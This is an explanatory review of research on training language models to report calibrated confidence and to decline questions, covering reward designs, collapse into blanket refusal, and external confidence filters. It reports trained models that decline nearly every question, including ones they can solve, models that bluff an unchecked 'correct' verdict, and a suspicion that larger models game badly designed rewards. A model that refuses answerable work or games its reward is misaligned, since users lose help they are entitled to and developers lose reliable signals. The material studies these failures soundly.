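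Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time and compared it with an RLCR model that they sampled three times. On short programming tasks, the new model averaged 1.38 correct solutions, compared with 0.89 for the RLCR model, and used less than half as many tokens. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses each, it found more of the accepted diagnoses, but its first choice was right less often (43% compared with 55%).

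The effect on calibration also varied. For the model's first answer, the ECE stayed low on the medical cases (0.01, compared with 0.02 for ordinary RLCR) and fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on programming, but rose from 0.13 to 0.31 on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to give them during training. Letting the model assign a probability to "none of these" might help, because the right answer is often not on the list when evidence is missing.

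### Small models and frontier models

None of the studies cited here applied a calibration reward to a frontier model. Apart from the early work on GPT-3, they trained models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Damani and colleagues suspect that the risk of a model gaming the reward depends on its size, and a more capable model might find a loophole in a badly designed reward more quickly.

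Wu and colleagues compared a small trained model with much larger ones, which they only prompted to state a confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the RLCR reward and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for o4-mini, although GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model 40%. Calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was similar for all three, at 0.16 to 0.18. So a small model can learn to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones unusually well on the kind of problem it trained on.

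Wu and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, the small model's calibration error was on a par with that of some frontier models. Its error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. This is still a poor result, because the small model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of that size means its average confidence was around 50%. Training had reduced the error from 0.82 and raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. GPT-5, which Wu and colleagues did not train, had an error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.84.

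## How can a model be trained to decline, and why can the training go wrong?

When a model states the probability that its answer is correct, someone else has to decide whether to use the answer. A model can also make that decision itself by replying "I don't know". Researchers first taught models to do this with example answers, and later with rewards that score declining differently from answering wrongly. Rewards have mostly worked better than examples, but under some conditions they train a model to decline almost every question, including those it can answer.

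### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and Lin address the problem that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer. In their method, as summarised in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the developer first finds the training questions that the model can't answer correctly, then fine-tunes it to answer those questions with "I don't know". They report that the model also learned to decline questions in tasks outside the training data.

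The labels are crude, though. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of R-Tuning as a baseline, sampling 256 answers to each training question and relabelling the question only if all 256 were wrong. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts therefore keeps its factual answer as the target, which trains the model to answer a question it almost never gets right.

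TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In a group of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and declining gets +1. If declining also scored −1, the two would tie and the model would learn nothing from the group. In a group with more right answers than wrong ones, the average reward is above 0, so declining gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely.

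The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
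| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning made this model decline nearly half the questions, but the answers it still gave were no more accurate than before, so declining at random would have worked as well on average. With TruthRL, the model declined about as often but lost hardly any right answers. R-Tuning did better with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising the share of given answers that were right from 27% to 46%, but that model declined 79% of the questions. With TruthRL, 59% of its answers were right and it declined fewer questions.

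After TruthRL training, the Llama model still answered too many questions on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where each question needs several facts. It got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher under its own training reward by declining every question.

### Raising the penalty

Wrong answers can do more harm in a hospital than in a quiz, so a penalty of 1 is less suitable there. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, a method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and an adjustable penalty, L, for a wrong answer. When L = 10, the model gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above about 91%.

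In one experiment, researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, each with one of six penalties for wrong answers. In these puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which. With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. Those models declined 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to distinguish easier puzzles from harder ones.

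With a larger penalty of L = 10, the model was declining 97% of the easier puzzles by step 80, but only about 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this temporary excess as the model learning where to decline. With L = 20, the model ended up declining everything.

They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on harder competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell from 87.6% to about 63%. The model lost about seven right answers for each further error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is that much worse than an "I don't know".

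A reply of "I don't know" can also trigger another attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the L = 1 model a puzzle again each time it declined, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, which means it had been declining many puzzles it could solve. The penalty is also hard to change after training. A single model that was given the penalty in its prompt became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than the separately trained models.

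### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

When a question is incomplete, answering "I don't know" is not much help. Abstain-R1, from Liang and colleagues, rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for declining such questions and identifying what is missing. If a question has no answer, the model gets 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for correctly naming the missing information, which a small judge model checks against a reference. If the question does have an answer, the model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. It gets a separate point for correct formatting.

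Unlike TruthRL's reward, this one gives the model no incentive to decline a problem because it is too hard. On a question that has an answer, a wild guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. Declining is the better choice only when the model judges that the question is probably faulty.

After training, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in the main test, up from 9.4%, and gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2% and gave a correct explanation for 46.5%. The trained model's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but it also wrongly declined 20.4% of them, up from 18.8%.

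Much of the gain in explanations came before reinforcement learning. Imitating 4,600 worked examples from DeepSeek-V3 raised the rate of correct explanations to 37.0%. Reinforcement learning without the extra reward for explanations then raised it to 50.2%, and adding that reward gained only about five more points. With five examples in its prompt, the original model reached 44.4%.

Liang and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty for declining answerable questions. It declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. When they instead left unanswerable questions out of the training data, accuracy on answerable questions reached 67.5%, ten points above Abstain-R1, but the model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

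### Why a model can learn to decline everything

Che and colleagues prove that a penalty for wrong answers can push a model towards refusing everything. Their proof depends on how the model learns when to answer.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability a and otherwise declines. A number v inside the model controls a through an S-shaped curve, so a is close to 1 when v is high and close to 0 when v is very negative. If an answer has a chance p of being right, answering scores m = (1 + L)p − L on average. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose value of v was v₀, the combined push on v is

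$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second is the pull back to the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), a factor Che and colleagues call gate saturation. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore learns very slowly from the reward, and the pull that should bring it back is weakened by the same factor.

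This explains why a model gets stuck, but not why it stops answering questions it knows. If every question had its own v, each would settle on the correct side of the threshold, except those very close to it. But in a language model, many questions rely on the same internal mechanisms. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of training questions and a 95% chance on the other 20%. Answering scores an average of −3.1 on the hard questions and +0.7 on the easy ones, or about −2.4 overall. The quickest way to raise the score is to answer all questions less often, including the easy ones.

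Che and colleagues' proof requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold.
- Declining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.
- The questions share a readout with a limited range, so the model can't quickly raise v for the easy questions while lowering it for the rest.

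The drift penalty can't be relied on to prevent this. If a model starts out answering 88% of questions, declining everything produces a drift of only about 2.1, which training multiplies by β. Typical values of β are between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points per question. In one example, the reward and the drift penalty balance only when the chance of answering is about one in ten trillion. Measuring the drift in the opposite direction would give a penalty that doesn't fade, but developers don't normally measure it that way.

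The collapse is also easy to miss. Declining everything scores 0, which is better than a negative average, so the reward rises towards 0 as the model stops answering. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

### How GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO adds a separate fault once answers become rare. Suppose that only one of G sampled responses gives an answer, which earns r, and the others decline and earn 0. The group's mean reward is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the one answer is

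$$A = \frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}\,/\,G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of r cancels. With G = 8, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 100. On average, the update favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so GRPO encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

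The effect applies only when the model answers less than about once per group. Above that rate, the penalty still determines the direction of the update. For questions in the disputed range, the two tendencies balance at an answering rate of roughly 1/G, so how often the model declines these questions depends on G, the number of samples the developer draws per group.

If all eight responses decline, every advantage is zero. When the model answers once in a thousand attempts, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some training systems discard such groups and draw new ones. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't fix the collapse, because the expected progress per sampled response stays exactly the same. Not dividing by the standard deviation restores the penalty, but the shared factor a(1 − a) remains.

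### What happened in small models

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, in a mixture much like the example above. The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or one for declining, so they could read the probability of each exactly. To rule out GRPO's division by the standard deviation as the cause, they used an algorithm that omits that step.

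The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, although it still got 94–97% right when forced to respond. The reward signal from the hard questions caused the drop, since the median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed that signal and changed nothing else.

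A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. It answered only about one in 10,000 attempts for about 6,000 updates, which is longer than most developers would wait. It then partly recovered, and by the end it answered the easy questions about 65% of the time on average.

These experiments are strong evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about how often it occurs in practice, because Che and colleagues designed the mixture to meet their conditions. They point out that TruthRL used a penalty of 1, the only value that GRPO's fault does not change, and that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than declining. That may not be the whole explanation, because on CRAG, one of the four sets of factual questions, the Llama model that never declined got only 43% right without documents, which is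 below the 50% threshold, yet the TruthRL model still answered 55% of the questions. If the training questions were similar, either one of the other conditions must not have been met or the training was too short.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove declining from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence q, and the developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

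$$w\,o + 1 - (q - o)^2$$

With w = 1, this is the RLCR reward plus a constant. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 and used 2, because RLCR gives only a weak incentive to improve on hard problems, and almost none when a model is always wrong and reports 0% confidence. Every response includes an answer and a confidence, so no single factor can shrink all the updates at once.

In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions and scored 0.199 per question. A model trained with the penalty answered no questions, while one trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and scored 0.194. With a penalty of 1, answering raised the score on average, and both methods worked.

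The language models also improved. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. However, if each model had simply reported its final accuracy, 69% or 94%, as its confidence on every question, the Brier scores would have been about 0.21 and 0.06. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, most of the improvement came from better answers, and the models' reported confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

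These experiments took the model's confidence from a probe of its internal state, so they don't show that the repair works for a probability stated in words. There is also some evidence that training a model to decline can beat a confidence threshold when the training doesn't collapse. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained to decline, with one trained in the style of RLCR to state its confidence. Their models scored higher whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large.

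### Can the model improve fast enough?

Che and colleagues' theory mostly treats the model's ability as fixed. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study what happens when the model gets better at the task while the reward pushes it towards an easier alternative.

Their main example is a model that has to say whether a computer program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which earns a payment b without any check. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays r, but only if the failing input is valid, which happens with probability p. The basic prediction is that honesty survives when

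$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

The same rule applies to "I don't know". GRPO compares responses only with each other, so adding L to every score doesn't affect the comparison. After this shift, a right answer earns 1 + L, declining earns L for certain and a wrong answer earns 0. The condition becomes p > L/(1 + L). This is the same as the answering threshold, except that p is now the model's average success rate before training rather than its chance of answering one question correctly.

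Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a run that starts below the threshold can recover if the model improves. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Half the runs used a checker that rewarded only valid attempts. The other half used a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but under the lottery, improving did not increase it.

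When pr/b started at 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest at first and then recovered. After 160 steps, they gave the honest verdict on 68–85% of the puzzles where a bluff was possible, compared with 1% or less in all four lottery runs. The checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which was enough to lift pr/b above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. When pr/b started at 0.80, honest attempts disappeared too soon, and every run collapsed. The same pattern would fit the excess caution that Mohamadi and colleagues saw, which was temporary at L = 10 and permanent at L = 20.

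The collapsed models still encoded the distinction between the two verdicts. A probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before training still ranked the puzzles accurately in ten collapsed models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. Training on correct programs makes the model more likely to answer "correct", which can reduce honesty early in training even when pr/b is above 1. Similarly, a large reward for finding bugs makes the model call correct programs buggy. Measurements on two code models before training gave an upper limit of about 2.2 for the ratio. At a ratio of 2, the trained models judged 79% and 78% of correct programs to be correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%. Each figure comes from one run, and the effect on the logic puzzles was at most a point or two.

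### A model that declined problems it had always solved

Bottman and Oblomkov also applied the rule directly to declining. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of L for a wrong answer. Before training, the model declined 2% of the problems and got 70.1% of the rest right, so the break-even penalty was 2.34.

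| Penalty L | Answering threshold | Runs | Declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more in both |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which an ideal decision-maker would have kept answering. At the low penalties, it still answered most of the problems it should have declined because its chance of success was below the threshold. In both cases, its decision to answer depended more on its average success rate than on its chance of solving the individual problem, as one would expect if the same mechanism in the model handles all the problems.

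At a penalty of 2.93, the model started just below the threshold but avoided collapse because its accuracy when answering passed 75% within 40 steps. At 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy and reached only 77% and 80% before it stopped answering. This test had no lottery, so it doesn't isolate improvement as the reason the model avoided collapse at the lower penalty. But it extends the evidence for collapse beyond Che and colleagues' set-up, since this model could write out its reasoning and declined on the last line.

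### Changing the reward during training

One response, suggested by Bottman and Oblomkov, is to train with a generous reward for honest attempts until the success rate has risen, then cut the reward. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that began this way ended 78–82% honest at a payoff where three runs without the first phase ended 20–47% honest. They didn't test this schedule on "I don't know" responses. They also describe KARL, whose developers had found that a fixed three-way reward made early over-caution permanent. KARL therefore separates exploration from learning when to decline.

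*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from TruthRL's reward and adjusts the credit for declining to the difficulty of each question, which it estimates from the group of responses to that question. If p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right, TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every response that declined. With one right answer, three wrong ones and four refusals, p̂ is 0.25 and each refusal's advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.88. With three right answers, one wrong one and four refusals, it falls from −0.38 to −0.88.

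They make the adjustment after GRPO has computed the advantages. Putting it in the reward would raise the group's average reward on hard questions and so weaken the credit for the rare right answer. When they tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

TruthRL already favours declining when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The example also shows that TIAR only strengthens this preference and leaves the threshold at 50%.

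The measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues scored models on how well they chose which questions to decline, and TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 data sets, close to the half expected by chance. In their abstract, they claim the best results in five of six categories, but in the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR led alone in one category and tied for first in another. Each result comes from a single training run. A weaker version of the adjustment did clearly worse than either no adjustment or a stronger one, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

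Che and colleagues discuss TIAR but didn't test it. They object that methods of this kind still treat declining as an action during training, so the shared factor that causes the collapse remains. TIAR also gets no training signal once a collapse is under way. If all eight responses decline, the group contains no attempts from which to estimate difficulty, and the method leaves the advantages at zero.

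## Can a filter outside the model do as well as training it to decline?

A developer can keep a model from collapsing into constant refusal by having a separate program decide when to decline. The model answers every question, a confidence estimator scores each answer, and the program withholds answers that score below a cutoff. Researchers call this selective answering. It can only work as well as the score, which developers can compute in several ways.

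### Token probabilities and self-assessment

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote the answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this tends to give longer answers lower scores. Two tokens at 80% each give 64%, while ten tokens at 95% each give 60%, even though every token in the longer answer was more probable. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities reduces this problem.

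*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a harder problem, which is that one meaning can be worded in many ways. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each wording then looks doubtful, although all three give the same answer.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and its own proposed answer in a new prompt, and asked whether the answer was true. The score, called P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True" as its reply. Computing it takes only one short extra prompt.

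P(True) worked better in larger models, up to the 52 billion parameters that Kadavath and colleagues tested. It also improved when the prompt listed several other answers the model had given to the same question. Its main weakness is that the same model writes and judges the answer, and models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model gives ten different answers to the same question, most of them must be wrong. Several estimators therefore sample a few answers and measure how well they agree. The simplest takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. Others use a small language model to judge whether one answer supports or contradicts another, and average the results over every pair.

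Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

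Suppose that seven of ten answers say G12C, two say G12D and one names a different protein. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 0.7(0.357) + 0.2(1.609) + 0.1(2.303) \approx 0.80$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This version only counts answers, so it works without access to token probabilities. The full version weights each group by the probabilities of the answers in it, and the two perform about equally well.

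Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so in the example the odd protein gets the same score as G12C. The score also depends on how the minority answers are spread. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, so it counts as more certain than the 7–2–1 split, where the top answer has more support. Counting agreeing pairs ranks the two splits the other way, because 22 of 45 pairs agree in the 7–2–1 split and 20 of 45 in the even one.

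The method can also group answers wrongly. When the model dated a television service's launch to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method treated these as different and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. More seriously, no measure of agreement can detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each question needs ten extra answers and many comparisons between them.

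### Probes

A probe doesn't require the model to generate extra answers. To build one, the developer collects a few thousand answers, marks each as right or wrong, and records the model's internal activations at the last token, then trains a small classifier to predict from those activations whether the answer is right. Running the probe takes almost no compute, but fitting it requires marked answers and access to the model's internals.

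The bigger worry is that the classifier may learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, which reads only the question and estimates whether the model will answer it correctly. It had some success on unfamiliar kinds of task, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested also did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and used it on another.

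Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy of the raw token sequences and 0.687 for the probe.

### How the estimators compare now

Semantic entropy no longer has such a clear lead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 estimators that need only a model's written output. This matters because many commercial services hide token probabilities and activations. The paper tested the estimators on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and most methods used five samples per question.

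On three sets of questions with free-form answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76, and the best measures of agreement reached 0.78. Asking the model once to state its confidence gave 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the prompt. Asking five times and averaging the stated confidences for answers with the same meaning gave 0.79 to 0.83. This was about as good as the best method that combined several signals, though no method was best in every test.

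Averaging can also worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of one set of conversational questions correctly, but averaging raised its ECE on them from 0.01 to 0.11 because a few stray samples pulled its confidence well below its accuracy.

The best estimator also depends on the model's size. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. The table gives some of their AUROCs for two models answering trivia questions from TriviaQA without writing out any reasoning.

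| Estimator | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy was among the best estimators for the smaller model, but it did much worse than P(True) and plain token probabilities for the larger one. This fits the earlier finding that self-assessment improves with model size. Results also depend on the task. On school mathematics problems, again without written reasoning, semantic entropy scored 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, no better than chance. A developer therefore has to test the estimators on their own model and questions.

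### From a score to a decision

If the score is a calibrated probability, a developer can use the answering threshold as the cutoff, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Most scores aren't calibrated probabilities. An entropy of 0.80, for example, doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of being right. But a filter only needs the scores to rank answers, so a developer can mark a batch of answers as right or wrong, sort them by score and choose the cutoff that gives an acceptable error rate.

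A cutoff that looks good on one batch of questions may do worse on the next. Conformal methods address this by choosing the cutoff with a mathematical guarantee, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to declining. Suppose a developer has 999 marked questions and wants the model to answer 60% of new ones. The developer sorts the 999 by uncertainty and sets the cutoff at the 600th lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions among the others. In 600 of those positions it is at or below the cutoff, so the model has a 60% chance of answering.

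Xu and colleagues also derive a guarantee about correctness. If n is the number of marked questions, c the number answered correctly, 1 − α the share of questions the model is meant to answer and 1 − β roughly the share of right answers that pass the cutoff, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose that 499 of the 999 answers are right and 450 of those pass the cutoff. The formula gives at least 74.8%, just under the 75% observed in the batch (450 of the 600 answers that passed). This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes that c/n is the exact chance that a new answer is right. c/n equals that chance on average over many batches, but in a single batch of 999 it can easily be off by a percentage point or two.

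An earlier conformal method limited the chance that the model both answers and is wrong. Xu and colleagues object that users can see whether the model has answered, so they need to know how often its answers are right. A model that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit under the earlier method.

These guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that the marked questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in what users ask about breaks this assumption. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* claims no conformal guarantee, although it tunes its cutoff on held-out questions. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all questions, so the rate on one subject can be much higher.

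Exact control of coverage also requires that no two questions have the same score. Semantic entropy calculated by counting ten samples can take at most 42 values, so ties are common, and a model may answer noticeably more questions than intended. The guarantee also covers only what the marking procedure counts as correct, a problem that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines in systems that write database queries.

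No choice of cutoff can make up for a weak model. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a proof that if a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target error rate is α, a method that makes no assumptions about the data must decline at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. To get from 30% errors to 5%, it must decline 26.3%. That minimum is what a perfect filter would need, one that withheld only wrong answers. Real filters also withhold right ones, so they have to decline more.

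### Comparing filters with trained models

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a filter can match a model trained to decline. They first had to make the comparison fair, because the share of all questions answered wrongly and the share answered correctly can rank the same two models in opposite orders. "I don't know" counts the same as a right answer in the first score and the same as a wrong answer in the second. A model that answers few questions can therefore beat one that answers many on the first score and lose to it on the second, as in the earlier example of models that answer 5% and 80% of questions.

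They avoided this by matching coverage. If a trained model answered 73% of the questions, they set the filter's cutoff to let through 73% too, then compared the error rates among the answers given.

To separate better answering from better withholding, Zhang and colleagues check what the starting model would have answered. Let r₀ be its error rate on all questions and c the coverage. The error rate among the answers given is then

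$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, so G_dis is 75% and 10 errors remain among 60 answers (16.7%). A version of the model trained to decline also turns down 40 questions, 30 of which the original model got wrong. On the other 60, it corrects five of the original model's errors but makes two new ones. That leaves seven errors (11.7%), fewer than with the filter, even though the trained model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

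The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of short factual questions, which the models answered without documents. The trained model, TruthRL, was rewarded +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. On average, the starting model had got 84.29% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was 84.64% for a semantic-entropy filter on the starting model, 74.84% for P(True) and 59.47% for token probabilities.

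So the best filter was as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. The published error rates imply that withholding at random would have scored about 55%, so token probabilities barely helped. Token probabilities did much better in the comparison by Ou and colleagues, perhaps because those models didn't reason before answering. Once a model has reached an answer through a written chain of thought, it may give that answer's tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

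TruthRL still made fewer errors than the filtered starting model because it had learned to answer better. Its G_ans averaged 5.07 points and was positive in all nine combinations of model and question set.

### Training for accuracy and then filtering

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a model trained only for accuracy should do as well once a filter is added. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They trained each model with GRPO, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then added a filter. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions, with TAPS's coverage matched to that of three methods that train a model to decline. One of them, UCPO, adjusts the credit for declining during training.

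| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to decline | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Starting model with semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Starting model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| TAPS with semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

Filtering the untrained model's answers was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but beating TruthRL also required training the model for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL with two other rewards for declining. Across all three versions, TAPS with a probe had a mean error rate 1.49 points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy, TAPS's mean error rate was only 0.17 points lower.

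The evidence supports a clear win for TAPS with a probe over TruthRL on one model and a tie on the other two. The 1.49-point lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model in the test, where TAPS with a probe won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, it won eight of 18, and its mean error rate was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons also overlap heavily, because the three versions of TruthRL usually answered about the same share of questions.

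Accuracy training sometimes made the models' own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama, where token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers. Probes stayed more reliable because the researchers fitted a new one after training. But the improvement in answers usually outweighed the loss of reliability, and accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons.

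A filter's clearest advantage is that a developer can move its cutoff at any time, whereas a model trained to decline has a fixed coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for declining (−0.5, 0 and +0.5), which should make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Yet coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, a reward of −1 for declining left the model answering nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although an ideal model would decline only if its chance of being right were below 5%. This further supports Che and colleagues' argument that a penalty in training gives poor control over when a model declines.

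### The case for training the decision into the model

All these results are for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions with short factual answers. Zhang and colleagues list larger models, questions with retrieved documents and tasks with many steps as untested. In each experiment, they also trained and tested on separate parts of the same question set. This helps a probe, because probes are known to do poorly on unfamiliar questions. TruthRL had the same advantage, so the results don't show which method would be hurt more by a change of subject.

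The marking was probably good enough for the comparison. A language model judged whether each answer was right, and it agreed with people on 91% of 300 sampled answers. In nearly all its mistakes, it failed to accept a right answer, and it did this at a similar rate for each kind of training.

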